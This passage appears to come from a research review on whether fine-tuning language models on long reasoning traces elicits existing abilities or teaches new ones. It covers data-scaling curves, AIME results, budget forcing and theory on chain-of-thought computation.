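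These experiments show that a model with relevant knowledge needs less information from fine-tuning. But a model that needs little information may still have lacked the ability, since knowing multiplication in one form could make a related skill much easier to learn while leaving something to learn. Ruling this out would require finding models that learn unusually fast in general and showing that their EDL stays high on skills they lack.

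In the experiments, small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeded about 1 bit per trained number in teaching, but only 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues suggest that adapters run out of capacity, though they call the theoretical basis for these thresholds an open question. Their explanation is plausible for teaching, but Tan and colleagues found that adapters can store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number, at least 20 times the elicitation threshold. The adapters used for elicitation must have had some other limitation. Perhaps they couldn't make the particular change needed to bring out the ability.

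### Long traces and competition problems

Nobody seems to have published either measurement for LIMO or s1. GSM8K is a poor substitute because its problems need only a few steps of school arithmetic, and a model that can solve them may still fail nearly every AIME problem.

The s1.1 traces allow a rough estimate of task complexity. They come to roughly 10 million bits, at about 1 bit per token, and full fine-tuning on them brought Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 60.0% on the 2024 AIME. A program that stored the traces and repeated the training would be over 2,000 times as long as the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter would take even more space to store, about 134 million bits, and the model scored only 50.0% with it.

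The true complexity may be much lower, since Ye and colleagues obtained most of LIMO's gain with 400 examples, and much of the wording in a trace probably doesn't matter. But the estimate is large enough to include a lot of new material. At the same rate, a 200,000-word mathematics textbook would take up less than 300,000 bits.

Reinforcement learning has produced smaller gains on the AIME with far fewer bits, as the 26-byte TinyLoRA adapter showed, but higher scores may need more bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, a 7-billion-weight math version of Qwen2.5 scored 13.3% before training. It reached 20.0% with 196 trained numbers, 30.0% with about 100,000 (200 kilobytes) and 40.0% with full fine-tuning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores come from 30 problems and the model did worse with 6,272 trained numbers than with 392.

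EDL would be awkward to apply to long traces because it isn't clear which tokens to include. EDL computed over the whole trace would measure the teacher's style along with its mathematics. Subtracting the test loss removes unpredictable choices of wording, but not consistent habits such as opening with "Okay, so I need to", which the student can learn and then predict. EDL computed over only the final answer would be close to zero, because the answer is easy to predict once the model has read the solution.

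EDL also measures how well a model predicts someone else's solutions. A model can get better at this without solving more problems itself, as some of the small Qwen models did in the 29-trace experiment.

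## Why does more training data keep helping?

After the first few hundred traces, training on another hundred thousand still improves a model a lot. In *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.0% on the 2024 AIME before fine-tuning, 54.3% after training on 100,000 traces and 69.0% after 1.2 million. If a few hundred traces only switched on an ability the model already had, the additional traces should add very little, so critics of the elicitation hypothesis take results like these as evidence that fine-tuning teaches the model something new.

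The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often sufficient to improve or elicit reasoning. More data can still help, because a set large enough to reach a good score may be far too small to reach the best one.

### Style levels off before accuracy

Raghavendra and colleagues made the objection in 2024, before LIMO. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on sets that started at 100 examples and grew into the thousands. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), programming, following instructions, and questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

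P = a · D^(1/b).

The fitted values for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K are a = 19.47 and b = 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. The formula gives 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for the full 7,500. A hundred examples are therefore enough for a decent score, though using all of them gives the best one. The formula must eventually fail, since it gives accuracies above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples.

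To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. They conclude that pretraining doesn't supply all of a model's capabilities, because models can improve their reasoning during fine-tuning, "or learn to apply it effectively". Supporters of elicitation believe the second of these possibilities.

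They also showed that preference ratings, which *LIMA* relied on, can hide the difference. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples. GPT-4o still chose the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time.

A model can keep improving for a long time without learning a new skill. In the earlier example of a 50-step solution, a model that got 5% of its steps wrong had an 8% chance of solving the whole problem. If each tenfold increase in data halves that error rate, the chance rises to 28%, then 53%, then 73% after three increases. Still, a process that takes a thousand times as much data is better described as practice than as "unlocking".

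### Facts from after pretraining

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For one event, the direct question was which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question was who that artist's father was. They gave the model the new facts either by fine-tuning it on the events and the direct questions or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. They did the same with a version they had already fine-tuned to answer two-step questions.

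| Model | How it got the new facts | Direct questions (%) | Two-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | It didn't | 8 | 12 |
| Pretrained | Fine-tuning | 65 | 37 |
| Pretrained | Prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Trained on two-step questions | It didn't | 32 | 27 |
| Trained on two-step questions | Fine-tuning | 81 | 55 |
| Trained on two-step questions | Prompt | 86 | 71 |

After fine-tuning, the direct questions test only memory, because the model trained on them. The two-step questions are better evidence of whether it can use what it learned. Fine-tuning on the events raised two-step scores by 25 points for the pretrained model and 28 for the model already trained on two-step questions, so both learned facts they could use. That earlier training made a larger difference when the event was in the prompt, where the gains were 22 and 44 points, respectively.

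This shows that fine-tuning can add knowledge, but not that LIMO or s1 worked that way, because the training data here contained exactly the facts the test required. Some of the facts may also have been easy to guess, since the model trained on two-step questions answered 32% of the direct questions before it had seen any of the events.

### Which AIME problems yield to more traces

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at individual AIME problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that LIMO and s1 used, on sets of 100 to 20,000 correct traces from R1, with five passes through each set. They sorted the 30 problems from the 2024 exam into four tiers and averaged the results over eight attempts at each problem.

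| Traces | Easy, 4 problems (%) | Medium, 10 (%) | Hard, 12 (%) | Extremely hard, 4 (%) | All 30 (%) | Solved at least once in 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 53.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 63.3 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 | 86.7 (apparently in 32) |
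| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 77.0 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 83.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 80.0 |

The definition of the tiers is partly circular. A problem counts as medium if models fine-tuned on about 1,000 traces solve it more than half the time, so 1,000 traces will be enough for most of that tier. But the definition doesn't determine how quickly the scores rise, or what happens to the hard problems afterwards.

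Accuracy on the medium problems rose from 8.8% with 100 traces to 82.5% with 500. The topic of the traces hardly mattered. Models trained on 1,000 traces about only calculus, only number theory or only geometry all solved about 90% of these problems. This supports elicitation, at least for mathematical facts, because calculus traces are unlikely to teach the geometry needed for an AIME problem.

Careful selection didn't help much either. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, a model trained on 1,000 random traces scored 55.7% overall, compared with 56.3% for s1.1 and 53.8% for LIMO. Choosing traces for similarity to the exam's medium and hard problems gave 56.0%.

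Most of the later improvement came on the hard problems. Sun and colleagues describe the gains there as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the data adds a similar number of points, up to a ceiling of about 65%. That ceiling comes from a model that another team trained on a million examples. Sun and colleagues' own models levelled off at around 50%.

They attribute failures on hard problems to instability over many steps. They split the solution to one geometry problem into four questions, which s1.1 answered correctly 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. The product of these rates is 33%, close to the 37.5% s1.1 got on the whole problem. QwQ-32B, which had much more training, got 87.5% on the last question and 75% on the whole problem. In this case, s1.1's weakness was mostly in one step that it could sometimes do, rather than in small slips throughout.

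The last column of the table also suggests that the later gains came from greater reliability. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts grew from 33.3% to 83.0% over the first 2,000 traces. It didn't rise at all between 2,000 and 20,000 traces, although average accuracy rose by several points. So if fine-tuning did let the model solve new problems, it did so mostly during the first 2,000 traces, when people usually assume it was only eliciting an existing ability. However, eight attempts are too few to show which problems the base model could never solve.

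None of the fine-tuned models made real progress on the four extremely hard problems. One is to find the probability that an octagon with corners randomly coloured red or blue can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. R1 kept organising the count by rotation, which leads to a very long calculation. Hints to find a shorter method didn't help, but it succeeded when Sun and colleagues told it to split the problem by the arrangement of the blue corners. R1 had most of the knowledge it needed but chose the wrong approach, and a student trained only on R1's traces may well do the same. Current models solve nearly every AIME problem, so the limit was specific to this training method and teacher.

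### From a thousand traces to a million

Sun and colleagues also tested two models that the OpenThoughts project had fine-tuned from the same Qwen model. The one trained on 114,000 examples scored 64.2% on the 2024 AIME, and the one trained on a million scored 71.7%. Training on 1,000 traces added 41 points, and training on a million added 16 more, although the larger sets also had different questions and included programming and science.

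A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained much more from large datasets. The table shows results from Guha and colleagues, who trained it on their OpenThoughts3 collection with QwQ-32B as the teacher. They don't restate the base model for the 12,000-example run, but it was probably the same. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
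|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | – | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 41.0 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

MATH500 scores were almost flat after 100,000 examples, while AIME and programming scores were still rising, so whether a model looks saturated depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require specialist knowledge, the score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% with 1.2 million examples. We would expect this if the traces taught few facts, but scores that low may be mostly guesswork.

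The 1.2 million examples contain far fewer questions, because Guha and colleagues had the teacher model answer each question 16 times. In their smaller experiments, training on fewer questions with several answers each worked about as well as training on more questions with one answer each. Much of the benefit of more data seems to come from more solutions rather than more topics.

With enough data, a weaker model can also close most of the gap with a stronger one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started 28 points behind Qwen on MATH500, but was five points behind after both had trained on 100,000 examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 5% to 37.0%. Under the LIMO hypothesis, a poorly prepared model should gain little from a few hundred traces, but a gain this large from 100,000 looks more like learning than elicitation.

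In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) found that scores on science and general reasoning tests rose steadily as they increased the number of R1 traces from 1,000 to 500,000, even when they picked the traces at random. They present this as evidence against the "less is more" view.

Developers of coding agents, which fix software by running commands over many turns, found similar curves in 2026. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that the share of software issues its model resolved rose logarithmically, from 6.2% with no fine-tuning to 57.8% with 60,000 examples, and began to level off after 48,000. The model also needed fewer turns and less reasoning text as the data grew. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-32B's average on seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8% with 100,000 examples. In their largest runs, more examples from the same few sources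 brought diminishing returns, so they added new sources. That suggests the model needed to see new kinds of task, although operating a computer may require more new learning than school mathematics does.

Training on reasoning traces can also lower a model's accuracy before raising it. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that training on 8,000 long traces cut Gemma3-1B's accuracy to about a quarter of its original level. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 traces, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its own. A researcher who stopped at 8,000 might have concluded that the smaller models had no knowledge to elicit.

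### More data or just more training?

Larger datasets usually mean longer training, so these curves mix the effects of both. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* by fixing the number of weight updates. They fine-tuned the pretrained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, each on one example. The model scored 42.3% on the 2024 AIME after training on 3,200 traces 16 times each, compared with 17.7% after training on 51,200 different traces once each.

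Much of that difference came from whether the model finished its answers. On GPQA, the model that saw each trace once finished 31% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, while the model that saw each trace 16 times finished 99%. Of the answers they finished, 43% were correct for the first model and 41% for the second. The comparison is imperfect because the questions a model finishes may be the easier ones, but repetition seems to have taught the model to reach a conclusion more than it improved the reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition elicits abilities the model already had, though they say the cause is an open problem.

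More data still helped when the number of passes was fixed, but only with a good teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes on mathematics traces from two Qwen3 models and averaged its scores on two AIME exams and GPQA. Going from 400 to 1,600 traces raised the average from 26.1% to 35.5% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the 0.6-billion-parameter one. If the extra traces had only given the student more practice, the teacher should have mattered less. The student probably gained something from the better traces, though it could have been a better way of working or just fewer bad habits.

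In April 2026, Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base, using 640 updates in every run. The model scored 61.7% on the 2024 AIME after eight passes over 2,500 traces and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000. It scored 66.0% after eight passes over all 20,000, in batches eight times as large. So with the same number of passes and updates, eight times as much data added about four points, much less than the usual curves suggest.

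They argue that researchers have often underestimated supervised fine-tuning by stopping too early. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on programming and science, and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, several of these scores fell at first, then rose above their starting level. Too much training can also hurt performance, which dropped on most tests, including mathematics, after 16 passes at a constant high learning rate.

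The kind of data also mattered. Training on human-written NuminaMath solutions to the same 20,000 questions barely changed the model's AIME score, which went from 14.7% to 14.0%, and lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Weaker models also gained little from the long traces, so more data keeps helping only if it contains something useful and the model can learn from it.

### What a cleaner curve could show

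If extra data only makes existing abilities more reliable, it should raise accuracy on problems the model already solves occasionally, without making new problems solvable. A model that pretraining prepared well should also need less data before its accuracy levels off. If extra data teaches new skills, the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts should keep growing, and some problems should become solvable only once the training set includes the technique they need.

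The evidence so far is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, coverage stopped growing after about 2,000 traces. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment with the stronger teacher, it rose from 55.0% to 66.6% as the training set grew from 400 to 1,600 traces. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models did about equally well after reinforcement learning on anything from 8 to 2,048 mathematics problems, while Llama models depended heavily on having more. This could mean that Qwen was better prepared, or just that it learned faster.

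The existing curves are too noisy and confounded to distinguish between the two explanations. Guha and colleagues used a learning rate eight times as high for their largest datasets as for their smallest. They also saw dips and jumps that retraining and retesting didn't fully explain. In most of the other curves, training gets longer as data is added, and few include the number of answers the model failed to finish.

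A better experiment would use one base model and one teacher, with the same number of passes and updates at every dataset size. Researchers would sample hundreds of answers to each test problem to distinguish problems the model rarely solves from those it never solves. They would also make a version of each dataset with one technique, such as counting by symmetry, removed from every trace. If the model improved just as much on problems that need the technique when the traces left it out, the extra traces were probably making an old skill more reliable. If it improved on those problems only when the traces included the technique, and the base model had never used the technique in any of its attempts, the traces probably taught it.

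## Does longer reasoning reveal an old ability or create a new one?

Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces write much more before they answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 920 traces, the fine-tuned model's responses were 12 to 17 times as long as the base model's. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation, and a base model that wrote for as long might do nearly as well. Researchers have tested this by forcing models to continue past the point where they would normally stop. But even a clear result wouldn't settle the question, because an ability that appears only with more computation could count as old or new.

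### How writing adds computation

Models such as Qwen and Llama are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, so it can chain at most 64 layers of calculation before it writes a token, however hard the question is. A layer can use results from earlier tokens, but only from the layers below it, so a result from the top of the stack can reach the bottom only after the model writes it as text. Once the model has written "53 − 6 = 47", the 47 enters the first layer as input, and the next calculation can use all 64 layers again.

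*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the transformer's effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution. A trace of 7,000 tokens would let Qwen2.5-32B apply up to 448,000 layers in sequence. But the tokens have to carry intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots as long as a worked solution did no better than when it answered immediately.

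Tracking a long series of rearrangements shows why intermediate results matter. Suppose five cups start in the order A B C D E and are rearranged by following a list of instructions. Swapping the first two cups gives B A C D E. Moving the first cup to the end then gives A C D E B, and swapping the second and fourth gives A E D C B. Each new row depends only on the previous row and one instruction, so someone who writes down every row can follow a list of any length, while someone who has to give the final order immediately must combine all the instructions at once.

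Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task, which mathematicians call composing permutations. Without written steps, the models mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing one of five objects. Models that wrote out the result after each step could solve the task even with few layers.

Worked solutions also give a model more information during training, so as a control, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same running results without feeding those results back in as text. These models did better than those trained only on final answers but much worse than those that wrote their steps, especially when the models had few layers. The written steps evidently helped by adding computation as well as by giving the model more to learn from.

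### What fixed depth rules out

For a list of ordinary length, a deep model can take a shortcut by combining the instructions in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a construction that needs log₂k + 1 layers for k permutations, or about 11 layers for 1,000. Theorists therefore ask what happens when the number of layers stays fixed and the input keeps growing.

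Under standard assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a parallel computer can solve in a fixed number of rounds. Composing permutations of five objects probably isn't in TC⁰, but this depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still describes even much larger classes as only believed to be more powerful than TC⁰.

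Assuming the same conjecture, Feng and colleagues prove that no fixed-depth transformer of reasonable size can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length or solve systems of linear equations of every size. With written steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. Both results use whole numbers modulo a prime, which avoids rounding.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how the power of a fixed-depth transformer depends on the number of steps it writes:

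| Steps written for an input of n tokens | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, including composing permutations of five objects |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

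A few reasoning steps add little. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific reasoning problem for which log n steps would help. The proof by Li and colleagues suggests why. Ten written bits have only 1,024 possible values, so a parallel computer could try them all at once, but it couldn't do this for 1,000 bits.

Li and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Without written steps, a model that stores each number with a fixed number of bits can't even determine whether a long enough string contains an even or odd number of 1s, but it can with polynomially many steps.

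These theorems describe the best possible weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal assume idealised attention and a slightly modified architecture, and Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length. The theorems show that a model can fail a problem when it answers immediately and solve it with the same weights when it writes out its work. But the base models in LIMO and s1 already wrote short worked solutions, so we need to know what happens when their solutions grow from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

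### Forcing s1 to keep working

Muennighoff and colleagues used a method they call budget forcing to control how long s1 reasoned. When s1 generates the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaces it with "Wait". In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry". After the program added "Wait", s1 reread the word and counted three.

| Times forced to continue | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
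|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |

When forced to continue reasoning four times, s1 solved two more problems on the 2024 AIME and three more on the 2025 exam, but its MATH500 score fell slightly. It averaged about 7,320 tokens of reasoning per problem when it achieved its best 2024 score. The gains levelled off by six continuations, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into a loop. The better model, s1.1, did not improve on either AIME with one or two continuations. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tried the same method on a different model, whose performance dipped at eight continuations.

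The word "Wait" seems to matter little. When Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 continue twice without adding the word, it solved only one fewer problem on the 2024 AIME than it did with "Wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, studied 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever write "wait". Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and 17 of the models still almost never used the word.

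More text doesn't always mean better reasoning either. Muennighoff and colleagues limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them and often removed the answer. The resulting model apparently learned to keep writing but not how to finish. It averaged 20,721 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem, about three times as many as a model trained on the complete examples. It scored 30.0%, compared with 50.0% for that model and 26.7% for the base model.

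Longer answers can also be less accurate. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled s1 repeatedly until it gave an answer below a length limit, accuracy was higher with lower limits. They suggest that short answers tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes that the model had to go back and fix.

### Giving other models the same room

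If s1 mainly learned to work for longer, its base model should also improve when forced to continue. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Appending "Wait" once raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 14.4%, and appending it twice raised it to 15.6%. These are averages over three runs, so each "Wait" added one correct answer out of 90. By comparison, fine-tuning on the s1 traces had raised the model's score by 23 points.

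The untrained model still had far fewer tokens to reason with than s1. It rarely wrote more than about 1,000 tokens at first, so two continuations probably left it well short of 7,000. Wu also prompted it for an efficient solution, which may be why its starting score was only half the 26.7% in the *s1* paper. Still, the model kept the same answer about 86% of the time after the first "Wait", so it didn't seem able to make use of the extra tokens.

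Wu also found that much of s1's apparent improvement with length arose because its shorter answers had been cut off. Any model does worse if it must answer before it has finished, whether or not it has trained on long traces. Many of s1's tokens were unnecessary, since it could still get the right answer with two thirds of its text removed.

Repeated sampling is another way to give the base model more computation. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model and took the most common one, but this still did worse than s1. Sixty-four short answers probably take more tokens than one s1 trace, but the model can't use one answer to improve the next, and a majority vote discards a right answer that appears only once or twice.

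*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared pass@k at equal token budgets for two pairs of models: DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The two models in each pair scored about the same on MATH500, but the reasoning model scored higher on the 2024 AIME and led by more on the 2025 exam. On puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, the non-reasoning models did as well or better at small sizes, the reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both failed at the largest.

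The lead on harder problems suggests that reasoning training did more than make answers longer. But newer exams are less likely to be in the training data, so the ordinary models may have relied more on memorised problems. The reasoning models also had far more training than a few hundred traces. The failures on large puzzles are harder to interpret, because a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move in a 64,000-token answer.

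On easy problems, long reasoning can reduce accuracy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% on basic mathematics with about 379 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft fine-tuned from it, scored 72.2% with about 6,066. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reasoning model's score fell to 53.5%.

### When the base model already reasons at length

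Newer base models may already write long solutions, so researchers can compare them with their trained versions over a wide range of lengths. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (*Budget Internalization*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, stopping each answer at about 8,000 tokens during training. They tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with different length limits.

| Tokens allowed | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
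|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| 8,000 | 9.2 | 50.4 |
| 16,000 | 34.2 | 56.5 |
| 32,000 | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| 64,000 | 78.8 | 56.5 |

The model learned to solve some problems with far fewer tokens, but it no longer benefited from having more. Anyone who tested it only at 8,000 tokens might therefore conclude that training had created a new ability, even though training seems to have taken one away at 64,000 tokens.

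Part of the gain at low token limits came from finishing an answer within the limit. A version trained with a 4,000-token limit gained about 35 points on AIME at that limit. When Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted the original model at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, its AIME score rose by 8.9 points, about a quarter of that gain. Interrupting it raised its GPQA Diamond score by 56 points, so it had often worked out the answer but hadn't stopped reasoning.

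They also forced the trained model to continue reasoning up to four times. This did not raise its AIME score at the 64,000-token limit, and they conclude that training had changed the reasoning itself, not only when it stops. The test was limited because forcing added fewer than 3,000 tokens on average, while the original model averaged about 27,000 per AIME problem.

Supervised fine-tuning had the same effect when the researchers cut the traces short, but not when the traces were naturally short. How much a model benefits from longer reasoning therefore depends partly on its training examples. If fine-tuning can remove a model's ability to make use of longer reasoning, it could plausibly also teach that ability.

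Other comparisons use the same weights with written reasoning switched on and off. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) covers 90 such pairs. In one line of models, some could handle only 10 to 15 items accurately without reasoning, but 70 to 85 with it. Since the weights were identical, the difference must come from the extra computation. In *ReasonLab* (2026), turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 12.7 points, but an eightfold increase in the token limit added at most 2.1 points to any of the four families tested. These models had already learned to reason at length, so the comparisons show what models can do with that training but not whether they needed it.

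### Why long solutions need error correction

Small errors add up over a long solution, as in the earlier 50-step example. A model that can't correct itself completes 100 steps only 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this around to ask how long a task can be at a given success rate. With accuracy p per step and a success rate s, the number of steps is

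H = ln s / ln p.

By this formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that one mistake ruins the solution. But in the paper's experiments, accuracy varied over a long task and models could sometimes correct their mistakes.

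Suppose the model checks each step, catches 90% of its mistakes and redoes those steps. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to about 0.1% per step, so the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. This works only if the model can recognise a mistake when it looks for one.

Checking can also do harm. In one of Wu's examples, a model first gave 9.11 as larger than 9.8, corrected itself after "Wait", and went back to the wrong answer after the next one. Suppose each forced continuation fixes a fraction f of wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of right ones. If those fractions stay constant, accuracy approaches

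f / (f + b),

however many times we force the model to continue. For example, if a model starts at 50%, fixes 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, its accuracy reaches 58% after four continuations and can never pass 67%. This could be why forcing s1 to continue helped at first and then stopped helping.

Shojaee and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when reasoning models worked on puzzles. On easy puzzles, the models often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On puzzles they failed, they often settled on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of their tokens on it. Pretrained OLMo-2 models showed a related weakness. They could often repair a flawed solution when the word "Wait" came after it, but otherwise tended to follow it.

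### The case for calling it elicitation

Supporters of elicitation can argue that the pretrained model could already do every step, and that fine-tuning only makes it do more of them. Ye and colleagues describe the computation a model does while answering as a "cognitive workspace", where it can apply what it learned in pretraining. On this view, a model that answers too quickly can fail at a problem it has the skills to solve because it doesn't write out enough of the intermediate steps.

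Mao and colleagues give a formal version of part of this argument. If a mathematics problem X has exactly one answer Y, then

H(Y | X) = 0,

which means that the question leaves no uncertainty about the answer. A model that fails isn't missing information about the answer, because the question already determines it. What the model lacks is a way to compute it, and Mao and colleagues say the real issue is whether the answer is computationally accessible.

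This can't settle the dispute, because the equation also holds for a model with random weights. Knowing how to do each step isn't enough either, because much of mathematical skill lies in choosing which step to take next. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out any computation of polynomial size by writing the result of one AND, OR or NOT operation at a time. Many models can work out "true AND false", but that doesn't mean they already have every ability that can be built from such operations.

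The case for elicitation would be stronger if the base model could also choose the steps. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) tested how much help it needs. A base model wrote most of each solution, and a reasoning model took over for one token wherever the two disagreed strongly. A few of these takeovers recovered much of the reasoning model's advantage, and the important ones were often early decisions about how to approach the problem. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a base model needs help mainly with a few choices.

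### The case for calling it a new ability

The opposing argument is that ability should be judged by what the whole system can do. If the base model can't solve a problem at any practical budget and the fine-tuned model can, fine-tuning has created an ability, even if the base model already had every part of it. Similarly, we wouldn't say that someone could already play chess just because they could move each piece.

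This view depends heavily on the word "practical". In Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiment, the original model looks incapable with 4,000 tokens and very capable with 64,000. Cheaper computing would make the longer budget practical, and the same weights would appear to gain an ability without any training. A claim about ability therefore needs a stated token budget as well as a limit on attempts.

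### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky drew a distinction that is useful here, between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge under limits such as memory and attention. Most English speakers stumble over "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died," but with time and a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. They can do this without learning any new grammar, so their difficulty was one of performance.

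By analogy, the base model's competence would be what it can do when we remove limits on its working space without changing its weights. If the model then solves the problem, its earlier failure was one of performance. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so it could change the model's competence as well as its performance.

The analogy also shows that the argument is partly about how to define competence. Suppose a model can apply any single rearrangement to the five cups but never writes down the intermediate rows, and one example teaches it to write them down. Someone who defines competence as knowing the individual steps will call this elicitation, while someone who also includes a method for combining them will call it learning. They could agree about everything the model does before and after training, so no experiment would settle their disagreement.

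But there are several ways in which fine-tuning could have improved the model, and these make different predictions.

| What fine-tuning improved | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| How long the model works | The base model closes most of the gap when made to work for as long. |
| Its choice of steps | The base model closes most of the gap when the tuned model makes a few key choices. |
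| The accuracy of each step | The tuned model is more accurate when both models get the same partial solution and the same next step. |
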